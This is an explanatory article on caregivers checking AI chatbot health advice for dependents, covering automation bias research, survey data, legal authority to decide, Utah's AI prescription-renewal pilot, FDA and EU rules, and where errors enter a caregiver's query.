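# Caregiver oversight of AI health advice: who decides, what the reviewer needs to know, and how to limit automation bias

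## What caregiver oversight of AI health advice is

Caregiver oversight of AI health advice means that a person checks an AI system's health advice before acting on it for someone else, such as a small child, a parent with dementia or a hospital patient. The advice might be to give a tablet or to stay home from the emergency department. The person who checks the advice and decides whether to follow it is the reviewer, who can be a caregiver or a clinician. A caregiver is anyone who looks after another person's health, whether an unpaid relative or friend or a paid care worker. A clinician is a doctor or nurse. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the advice.

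Schoening and Cotliar (2026), in *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey*, describe a mild case from Schoening's own experience. Her husband lost the ability to walk within weeks, and the couple received his MRI report through a patient portal, in language meant for clinicians. She removed his name, pasted the text into ChatGPT and asked for a plain translation, the possible diagnoses, the treatments and the kind of specialist to see. ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that answers questions in prose. The couple learned from its answer that he probably needed spinal surgery. Schoening then put the same question to Claude, another LLM, to see whether the two agreed. This is one family's account, by an author who works in patient advocacy and AI. The case is mild because her husband could read the answers and make up his own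 mind, which many people who depend on caregivers cannot do.

Checking health advice is hard even when it concerns one's own body, and harder for a caregiver. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, a 2026 study of people describing their symptoms to chatbots, six of 15 participants worried that if they started with their most serious symptoms, they would leave out something else important. Four relied on questions that clinicians had asked them in the past, such as when the symptoms started, how often they occurred and how bad they were. A caregiver has to answer those questions by watching the person, or from what a toddler or a confused parent can report.

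The caregiver also gets less feedback. Someone who follows bad advice about their own stomach will often feel the result and stop, whereas a daughter may not learn that her father feels worse if he can no longer tell her. An adult may take a foolish risk with their own health, but the law partly determines whether a daughter may take that risk for her father. But a caregiver sometimes notices what the patient would not think to report. Schoening recorded how fast her husband had declined so that the surgeon would have a first-hand account.

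Advice that suits one person can harm another. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected real ChatGPT conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had a second AI model score the answers for safety. About one in four health conversations that looked safe in isolation were rated unsafe once the scoring model also had details the user had revealed in earlier chats. Fasting, for instance, carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone with an ulcer. The scores estimate risk and don't count actual injuries. The problem is probably worse for caregivers, because a chat history is likely to hold more about the person typing than about the person who is ill.

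### Two kinds of AI advice

AI-generated advice is advice for which a model composes both the wording and the content to fit the case. In an example from AARP's *How AI Can Help Caregivers*, a caregiver tells ChatGPT that her mother has just been diagnosed with vascular dementia and asks for guidance. No clinician sees the answer before she reads it. The answer may well be good. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on artificial intelligence in aging research and education* (Perone, Abadir and colleagues, 2025) discusses a pilot study in which ChatGPT performed at a high level when answering dementia caregivers, though it was occasionally inaccurate and had trouble with questions that depended heavily on context.

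AI-selected advice is advice that people have written and approved beforehand, with an algorithm choosing what to send a particular person and when. Suppose a mother uses an app for her son's asthma. Nurses have written and approved a few hundred short messages for it. Because she logged a night-time cough yesterday, the software sends her the message about checking that he uses his inhaler correctly.

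The reviewer's job differs between the two. A clinician has already checked the asthma message for accuracy, so the mother only has to judge whether it fits her son tonight. The daughter has to judge both whether the content is true and whether it fits. Schoening and Cotliar compare generative AI to a writer and non-generative AI, which sorts or classifies, to a judge. Their distinction is close to this one, but an LLM can also pick messages from an approved stock, so the reviewer's job depends on where the words came from rather than on the type of AI.

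### Ways for a reviewer to go wrong

A caregiver over-relies on AI advice by accepting it when it is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right. Suppose a father asks a chatbot about his baby's breathing. If he follows wrong advice to wait until Monday, he has over-relied. If he dismisses correct advice to go to hospital now as excessive caution, he has under-relied. A caregiver can easily eliminate one mistake by making the other more often. For example, a caregiver who rejects all advice will never over-rely, but will get no benefit from the advice.

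Two older terms, both defined in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describe how over-reliance comes about. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated suggestion, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. The father who waits until Monday makes a commission error. A son might make an omission error after asking a chatbot how his mother should take her new blood pressure tablets. The answer about timing is correct, but it leaves out that the tablets interact with a painkiller she already uses, and he does not think to check. Omission errors are probably harder for a family to catch, since everything in the answer can be true.

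Many of these errors come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A caregiver who has no other information and no one to ask may reasonably follow wrong advice, and it would be unfair to call that bias. The term fits best when the caregiver had access to evidence against the advice.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s, above all from the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked together on a NASA programme. Airlines had introduced cockpit computers to reduce human error, and the researchers suspected that the computers were also causing new kinds of error.

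One experiment in Skitka's report shows the pattern clearly. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six more.

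On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, even though the aid produced mistakes that unaided students rarely made. Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, but their doubt did not make them check it when it failed.

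These were students working at a screen, with nobody's health at stake. Their errors are more striking because they had instruments beside the aid that were always correct, which caregivers almost never have. These differences also mean that the numbers do not transfer directly to caregiving at home.

A second person may not catch what the first one misses. In an experiment by Skitka and Mosier, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong directives. Both crew members were watching the same display. A caregiver who knows the patient has information that is not on the screen, so the result applies less to caregivers than to reviewers who see only what the first person sees.

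*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, reports that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, that this affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review concerned operators of automated systems, not parents, but a parent giving medicine to one child while cooking for two others also has tasks competing for their attention.

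The idea entered health care through clinical decision support, software that gives recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011; journal issue 2012) systematically reviewed the evidence, with a focus on health care. Consistent with Skitka's result, it starts from the premise that most research finds clinicians perform better overall with such software, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Later trials have measured automation bias in clinicians shown AI suggestions. A further worry is that LLMs' fluent, confident prose will make people check even less. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of clinical reasoning, treats this as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

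### How many people ask, and for whom

About a third of American adults now take health questions to AI. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI chatbots for physical or mental health advice in the past year. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese for the polling company Gallup, reports 25% among more than 5,500 adults surveyed in late 2025. Gallup asked only about the past 30 days, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The newest figure is from the Pew Research Center. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in June that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Regular use is growing quickly, and a separate KFF (2026) poll in May found that 29% use AI for health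 information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

Some of these users act on what they read without a professional check. In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among Gallup's recent users, 14% said AI information had led them to skip a visit, but only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy, so some evidently act on advice they do not fully believe. In KFF's May poll, 44% of all adults were not confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot.

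There is little good data on how many caregivers use AI. KFF's questions about use concerned the respondents' own health, and the Gallup and Pew findings don't give a separate figure for people asking on someone else's behalf. The best available estimate comes from *Caregiving in the Digital Age* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that 7% of unpaid caregivers were using AI agents such as ChatGPT to support their caregiving in December 2025. The question tables in NORC's *Spotlight on Health* list 321 caregivers in the sample, so 7% is about 22 people. The survey also defined care as help given because of age, illness, disability or special needs, which excludes parents whose otherwise healthy child has a fever. Caregiver Action Network (2026) found that 59% of 272 family caregivers had tried AI or used it regularly, but it recruited them through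 an email list, and people who answer a technology survey from an advocacy group are unlikely to be typical.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. In one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions, the user was asking about someone else, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, caution that the reasons for asking on a dependent's behalf may affect how accurate and complete the information is. They also found that questions about symptoms increase in the evening and at night, when a caregiver is least likely to reach a clinician.

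Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found lower shares, and large differences between women and men. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The shares were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, and 6% and 1% in Brazil. In India, the share was 3% for both. The users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing platform, so these figures are not national estimates. Both studies count conversations rather than people. There is good evidence that a substantial number of caregivers and parents consult AI about a dependent, but no reliable figure for the share who do.

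AI companies are starting to offer chatbots that use people's medical records. Perrone (2026), in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January. OpenAI says the product can analyse a user's medical records, wellness apps and data from wearable devices. In early March it still had a waiting list, and Anthropic offered similar features to some users of Claude. Both companies said that their programs were no substitute for professional care and that people should not use them to diagnose conditions. Microsoft has a comparable service, and its *About Copilot Health* page says users can connect a wearable or a health record to get more personal results. In a KFF survey, 13% of all adults said they had already put personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, into an AI tool.

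A connected health record could spare a caregiver from having to remember every drug and test result. It could also mislead if, for example, a daughter holds the account and the record is hers, but she is asking about her father. In both cases the answer will look better informed, and she will have less obvious reason to doubt it. A family or care home that relies on such advice therefore needs to settle who decides when the patient cannot decide alone, what the reviewer needs to know about the patient and the advice, and how to keep the review from becoming a formality in which somebody reads the answer, finds it sensible and does what it recommends.

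## Who has the authority to decide

Deciding on health advice involves four separate roles: recommending a course of action, giving the approval required before it goes ahead, vetoing something that would otherwise go ahead, and answering for the result, which can mean explaining it to the family, losing a licence or paying damages. Companies and regulators often fail to distinguish these roles when they promise that a human is "in the loop".

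Approval and veto differ most when the reviewer does nothing, because a system that gives her only a veto then proceeds as if she had agreed. If a nurse must approve a dose and forgets to review it, the patient goes without it, but if she can only veto the dose, the patient gets it even if it's wrong.

### Where a caregiver's authority comes from

A caregiver holds the power to approve on the patient's behalf. Parents have this power over their young children's care almost automatically. In the United States they can consent to treatment or refuse it, but a court can overrule a refusal that puts the child in serious danger. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a child labour case, the Supreme Court stated the principle that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. A father who can ignore a chatbot's advice to go to hospital with his own chest pain has much less freedom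 to ignore the same advice about his son.

Parental authority also shrinks as the child grows up. US states let minors consent to some kinds of care themselves, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises clinicians to seek a younger child's assent, meaning the child's agreement, even where it has no legal force.

Being related to an adult does not by itself give anyone the right to overrule that person while they can still make their own decisions. Once they cannot, the decision passes to a surrogate decision-maker, someone with legal authority to make health decisions for them. The patient may have named one in a health care power of attorney, or a court may have appointed a guardian. For patients who have neither, most US states have a statute that lists relatives in order of priority. A power of attorney over money does not normally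 cover health decisions.

Under the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model law for US states, a surrogate must follow the patient's instructions and known wishes rather than their own preferences. If these do not settle the decision, the surrogate acts in the patient's best interests. A chatbot has no access to the patient's wishes unless the caregiver types them in. Its advice can be medically sound even when the surrogate has no authority to follow it. For example, it might recommend hospital care for a father who has written that he does not want to go back to hospital.

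Capacity, the ability to make a decision for oneself, can vary with the decision and from day to day. A man with moderate dementia may be able to choose between a painkiller cream and a tablet, but not to weigh up stopping a blood thinner. His daughter can tell a chatbot that he has dementia, but the diagnosis does not determine whether he can decide about the blood thinner. If he can, the decision is his. Even if he can't, his objection still matters, because forcing a frightened person to take a tablet is itself harmful.

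Many helpers, such as a neighbour, a friend or a grandson far down the statute's list, have no legal power. They can remind, observe and call an ambulance, but they cannot consent on the patient's behalf. The law in England and Wales gives them more protection. Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers anyone who gives care to a person who lacks capacity, as long as they took reasonable steps to check capacity and reasonably believed the act was in the person's best interests, but it does not excuse negligence. Paid care workers have less freedom because they work under a care plan and local rules about who may give medicines. An aide who changes a dose on a chatbot's advice probably exceeds her authority even if the advice is right.

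None of this authority lets a caregiver prescribe. A surrogate can accept or refuse a treatment that a clinician offers, but cannot order one.

### Four ways to divide the powers

| Arrangement | Who recommends | Who approves | Who can veto | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver decides alone | AI | Caregiver | A patient with capacity | Mainly the caregiver |
| Caregiver decides, clinician on call | AI, and the clinician if asked | Caregiver | A patient with capacity | Caregiver, and the clinician for their own advice |
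| Clinician approves first | AI | Clinician, with consent from the patient or surrogate | Patient or surrogate, pharmacist | Clinician and employer |
| System acts, people audit afterwards | AI | Nobody for the single case; clinicians and regulators approve the rules | Patient, pharmacist, regulator | Company and a named clinician, in ways courts have not tested |

A caregiver who decides alone can do only what any layperson may do, such as give an over-the-counter medicine or choose whether to seek care. Some of these choices can still be dangerous, such as waiting at home instead of seeking care, which a caregiver can do without anyone's permission.

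Putting a clinician on call is often an improvement, but the caregiver has to realise that the case needs one. If a father gets wrong AI advice that his baby's breathing is fine, he has no reason to call the clinician who could correct it. The arrangement works better if something other than the caregiver's own worry triggers the call, such as a fixed list of symptoms.

Clinician approval removes that weakness because every case reaches a professional. A later audit can protect future patients, but it happens after the current patient has taken the drug.

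### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has been testing a move from clinician approval to audit. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules so that a company can try a product, and in January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic. In *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Azra Bihorac describes the prescription renewal service from the patient's side. A patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks her medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4.

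In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI can send renewals straight to the pharmacist. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that each group of medicines moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests retrospectively, according to Nonalgorithmic, and after that the system calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it. The AI cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

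Early coverage made the pilot sound more autonomous than it was. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* called it a programme "without physician involvement", though the same article mentioned the review of the first 250 prescriptions. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for a suspension in April, and that the Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described physician approval as compulsory. Utah has therefore learned mostly about clinician approval so far, and little about unsupervised AI.

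In the state's five-month results, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. So in six or seven of every hundred requests, the AI recommended renewal but the physician wanted more information first. Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

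The 91% may overstate the system's performance, because the physicians based their judgement on information the AI had gathered, much as Skitka and Mosier's two-person crews shared one display. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no evidence in the public materials that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. If a father's kidney function has worsened since his last prescription and neither the AI nor the reviewing physician can see the blood test, a second opinion adds little. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed part of this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), where it considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record.

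Later figures are harder to interpret. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, according to data that KUER published and Nonalgorithmic summarises. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state.

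An audit also depends on somebody noticing harm. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company reports complaints and any adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. If a mother becomes dizzy on a renewed blood pressure drug and her son attributes it to her age, the audit will probably never include her. When a system acts without prior approval, a caregiver who watches for side effects and reports them is part of the audit, even if nobody has told them so.

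Utah has already gone beyond renewals. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions there on 5 October. A physician reviews every prescription in advance until the app has treated 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, the AI prescribes without advance approval and a physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of them each month. The pilot covers only eight skin creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a monthly sample is easier to defend than it would be for a heart drug.

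### Who answers when the advice is wrong

The written terms of the Utah pilot appear to assign responsibility clearly. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating its service, and leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy against the company. Doctronic also agrees to hold harmless the two state bodies that signed it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds that every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name, and that companies must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

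A patient may still struggle to use those rights. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers report that Doctronic's terms deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration, and that Utah has excused the company from the normal rules on keeping medical records and giving patients access to them. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, also found that the terms disclaim liability, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. This is hard to reconcile with the state's assurance that its contracts forbid companies to disclaim liability broadly. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says courts have not resolved who pays, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

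A physician's name on the prescription can also lead people to blame the wrong party. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem and developed it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its maker. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the criticism fell on operators whose equipment had left them confused about what was happening.

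A physician whose name appears on an acne prescription she has never read could be blamed for it. Utah argues that naming a physician gives patients an accountable practitioner, and somebody does need to be accountable. Whether this is fair to the physician depends on how much control she has. Holding her responsible is reasonable if she wrote the protocol, sees the results and can stop the service, but if she only lends her licence, the company should carry most of the blame.

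A family caregiver can also be blamed for an AI system's mistakes. Chatbot companies tell users not to rely on their products for diagnosis, so if a daughter follows a confidently worded wrong answer, it is easy to say she ignored the warning. She did not design the system and could not see which patient details it had missed. She still has some responsibility, particularly if she overlooked an obvious danger sign, but a disclaimer should not transfer all of it to her.

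### The US rule on software for caregivers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's current interpretation of the exemption dates from 29 January 2026 and is reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as continuous glucose readings. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health care professional. That professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and the FDA suggests what information to disclose for this purpose.

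Software for caregivers fails the third criterion because it is not intended for health professionals. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. For example, a program that lists asthma treatments can be exempt if it is intended for doctors, but it is a device if it gives the same list to a child's mother.

The FDA has not necessarily checked a product that counts as a device. The agency can choose not to enforce its requirements where it considers the risk low, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that its existing digital health policies still cover software for patients and caregivers. The definition also depends on what the maker intends the software to do. A company that sells a general chatbot and tells people not to use it for diagnosis can argue that it is not selling a medical device,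 even if thousands of parents use it as one. The rule may therefore do little in practice for patients and caregivers, even though it is formally strictest for them because they are least able to check an answer.

The law firm Covington pointed out that the FDA's January 2026 revision of its 2022 guidance contained no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. Drafts of the 2022 guidance had proposed waiving enforcement for some consumer tools, but the final version dropped the proposal, and the revision did not restore it. Covington expected the FDA to address such tools, if at all, in a separate policy on software and mobile apps.

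Lawyers commenting on the 6 January 2026 version, which the FDA replaced later that month, disagree about how far it loosened the rules, including those based on automation bias. The 2022 guidance had treated support for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion, partly because people in a hurry rely more on automation. The new text moved both automation bias and most of the wording about urgency to the fourth criterion. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, Cooley called the update incremental and said the concern about automation bias was still controversial because the FDA supports it with a single aviation journal article from 2004. Covington also concluded that the agency's approach to time-critical decisions had not changed.

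Other firms saw a bigger change. Polsinelli's lawyers wrote in *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) that the FDA had generally softened its approach, but warned that software for urgent decisions is still more likely to count as a device. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) called the changes a significant shift, but it covered a wider set of them, including new guidance on wellness products and the withdrawal of an older document.

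Cooley and Covington have the better reading on automation bias. The 29 January version still defines it and names errors of commission and omission, and under that version software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still fails the fourth criterion. The FDA instead loosened its policy on single recommendations. It will now leave alone software that offers a clinician one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with bad options, but the clinician has no alternative on the screen to compare, which could make a wrong recommendation harder to catch.

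### State laws that reserve decisions for clinicians

The FDA regulates products, while US states license the people who practise medicine and ordinarily allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah had to waive such rules before its pilot could begin, and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

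Some states have added laws aimed at AI. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in effect since January 2025, health insurers can use AI to review claims, but only a licensed physician or other qualified professional can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions and requires them to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

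These laws restrict insurers, professionals and companies. They do not forbid a daughter from asking a chatbot about her father's mood and acting on the answer at home. The California law can still help her if an insurer refuses to cover his treatment, because she can insist that a qualified person make that decision.

### The European rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, which the overseer must be able to remain aware of. This requirement is modest, because awareness did not protect the students Skitka studied from the bias.

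These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. In the Act's 2024 text, this second category includes medical devices that an outside body must assess. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose will often fall outside both categories.

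The Act also places duties on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 3's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A son who consults an app about his mother at home is therefore not a deployer, while a care home that uses the same app for its residents is. A self-employed care worker probably is too. The status of a relative who receives a public allowance for caring is less certain, though the allowance alone probably does not make the care a professional activity.

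The exclusion is sensible because auditing a son's home would be intrusive. But it means he depends on the provider's design and has no employer obliged to train him.

### Who should have the last word

Clinicians have a good claim to approve advice when a safe decision depends on things a family cannot see. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months (cited in Nonalgorithmic). Some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. A pharmacist told Drug Topics (2026) that she can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, but the AI cannot. The main objection is that there are too few clinicians. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that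 an executive at Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. Clinicians who have only seconds for each case may approve advice without properly reviewing it.

The argument for letting caregivers decide is that they know the patient, are there at night and often hold the legal power to consent. Many decisions also depend on what the patient values. Medical training alone can't settle whether a frail woman should endure another trip to hospital for a small chance of benefit. But a caregiver with the authority to decide may still be unable to spot a wrong dose, and their interests can differ from the patient's. An exhausted husband, for example, may welcome advice that his wife can wait until morning for care because it lets him sleep.

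Letting AI act alone on a narrow set of tasks makes sense where the tasks are routine and delay is itself harmful. People who run out of blood pressure tablets may stop taking them, and a quick renewal could prevent that. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions anecdotal reports of round-the-clock access and help in several languages, but says the office does not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The main objection is that the set of tasks rarely stays narrow. Mello warned about this scope creep, and within a year Utah had approved AI to renew some psychiatric drugs and write first-time acne prescriptions. Each expansion may be defensible, but the evidence from one does not apply to the next.

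Each of the three arguments holds for some decisions, so who has authority should depend on the decision. The table below is the author's synthesis, which no regulator has adopted and no trial has tested. If a case fits two rows, the more cautious one applies.

| Severity if the advice is wrong | Reversibility | Urgency | Patient's capacity | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (a moisturiser for dry skin) | Easy | Low | Has capacity | The patient, with the caregiver's help if wanted |
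| Minor | Easy | Low | Lacks capacity | The parent or surrogate, who seeks the patient's assent |
| Minor, within a written protocol (renewing an acne gel) | Easy | Low | Has capacity | The AI system, if the patient can stop it and clinicians audit it |
| Moderate (an over-the-counter painkiller alongside other medicines) | Usually possible | Hours to days | Either | The patient or surrogate, after checking with a pharmacist or nurse |
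| Serious (starting, stopping or changing a heart drug) | Difficult | Days | Either | A clinician approves first, and the patient or surrogate consents |
| Serious (trouble breathing, signs of a stroke) | Difficult or impossible | Minutes | Lacks capacity or unclear | Whoever is present calls emergency services, without waiting for AI advice or approval |
| Serious | Difficult or impossible | Minutes | Has capacity | The patient can refuse treatment, but anyone can still call for help |

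## Where errors enter between the question and the caregiver's action

A daughter asks a chatbot what her 78-year-old father can take for a sore knee. She does not mention his chronic kidney disease. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen with food, and she gives it to him three times a day for two weeks.

A few days of ibuprofen would be reasonable for many adults. It is riskier for her father because ibuprofen is an NSAID, a type of painkiller that can reduce blood flow to kidneys that are already working poorly. The 2012 guideline from KDIGO, an international kidney disease organisation, bases its advice on the filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys clean the blood. It advises against prolonged NSAID use when the rate is below 60 and against any use when it is below 30. It also warns against combining NSAIDs with some common blood pressure drugs, such as ACE inhibitors, which many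 people with kidney disease take. One tablet would probably do little harm if her father's disease is mild, but two weeks of tablets could do serious damage if it is advanced.

Five steps separate the question from the tablet: what the daughter tells the chatbot, what it produces, what it displays, what she understands, and what she does. She leaves out the kidney disease at the first step, but each later step is a chance to catch the mistake.

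### What the caregiver tells the system

The daughter leaves out her father's kidney disease because she is asking about a knee. To mention it, she would have to know that some painkillers can harm the kidneys, and if she knew that, she might not need to ask. She may also know only that he sees someone about his kidneys, and a neighbour or paid care worker may not know even that.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when ordinary people consult an LLM. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written patient cases. Three doctors had revised each case until they agreed on the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and four others had listed the medical conditions it might involve. The trial randomly assigned participants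 to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full text of a vignette. When participants questioned the same models, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. The drop therefore came from what people typed and how they asked.

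The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant whose vignette described gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

A single missing detail may change the answer completely. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their vignette were signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model correctly told that person to get emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, since the messages were so similar. It is also an example of a user leaving out the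 most important fact and the model not asking about it, as a doctor would have.

Several participants also limited what the model could usefully reply by asking narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. "What should I check before I give Dad a painkiller?" would be more likely to bring up his kidneys than the narrower "Can I give Dad ibuprofen for his knee?"

Caregivers can also pass on their own opinion of how serious the problem is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of such opinions as part of a larger test of triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care). The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, some with a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring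 levels of urgency were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13% of responses with such a remark and 3% without one. Most shifts were towards less urgent care, according to the abstract on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website. The researchers found no such effect in cases with one clearly correct answer that called for prompt care.

The vignettes were in the first person, so the patient was quoting a relative who played down the symptoms. When a caregiver types the question, she is that relative, and her view may colour the whole message. A daughter who writes that her father always makes a fuss about his knee has played down his symptoms herself, perhaps without noticing. No one has shown that such a remark has the same effect when the caregiver writes it, but it seems likely.

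### What the system produces

If the chatbot knows only that an elderly man has a sore knee, ibuprofen is an ordinary suggestion. The chatbot errs at this step if it recommends ibuprofen without asking about his kidneys, stomach, heart and other medicines, or at least warning about them.

*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, describes a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama. The chatbots suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history, left out emergency precautions for miscarriage, and recommended water for infants, which is unsafe.

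AI health assistants seem to have persistent trouble fitting advice to a particular patient. *Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization of a Large Language Model* describes an LLM-based assistant that caregivers were already using for their children. Paediatricians rated its answers more highly after experts worked to improve it, but it still had trouble making assessments that depended on the child's age and stage of development. The pilot study of dementia caregivers that Perone and colleagues discuss found a similar weakness. Both findings are especially relevant because they are based on caregivers' questions.

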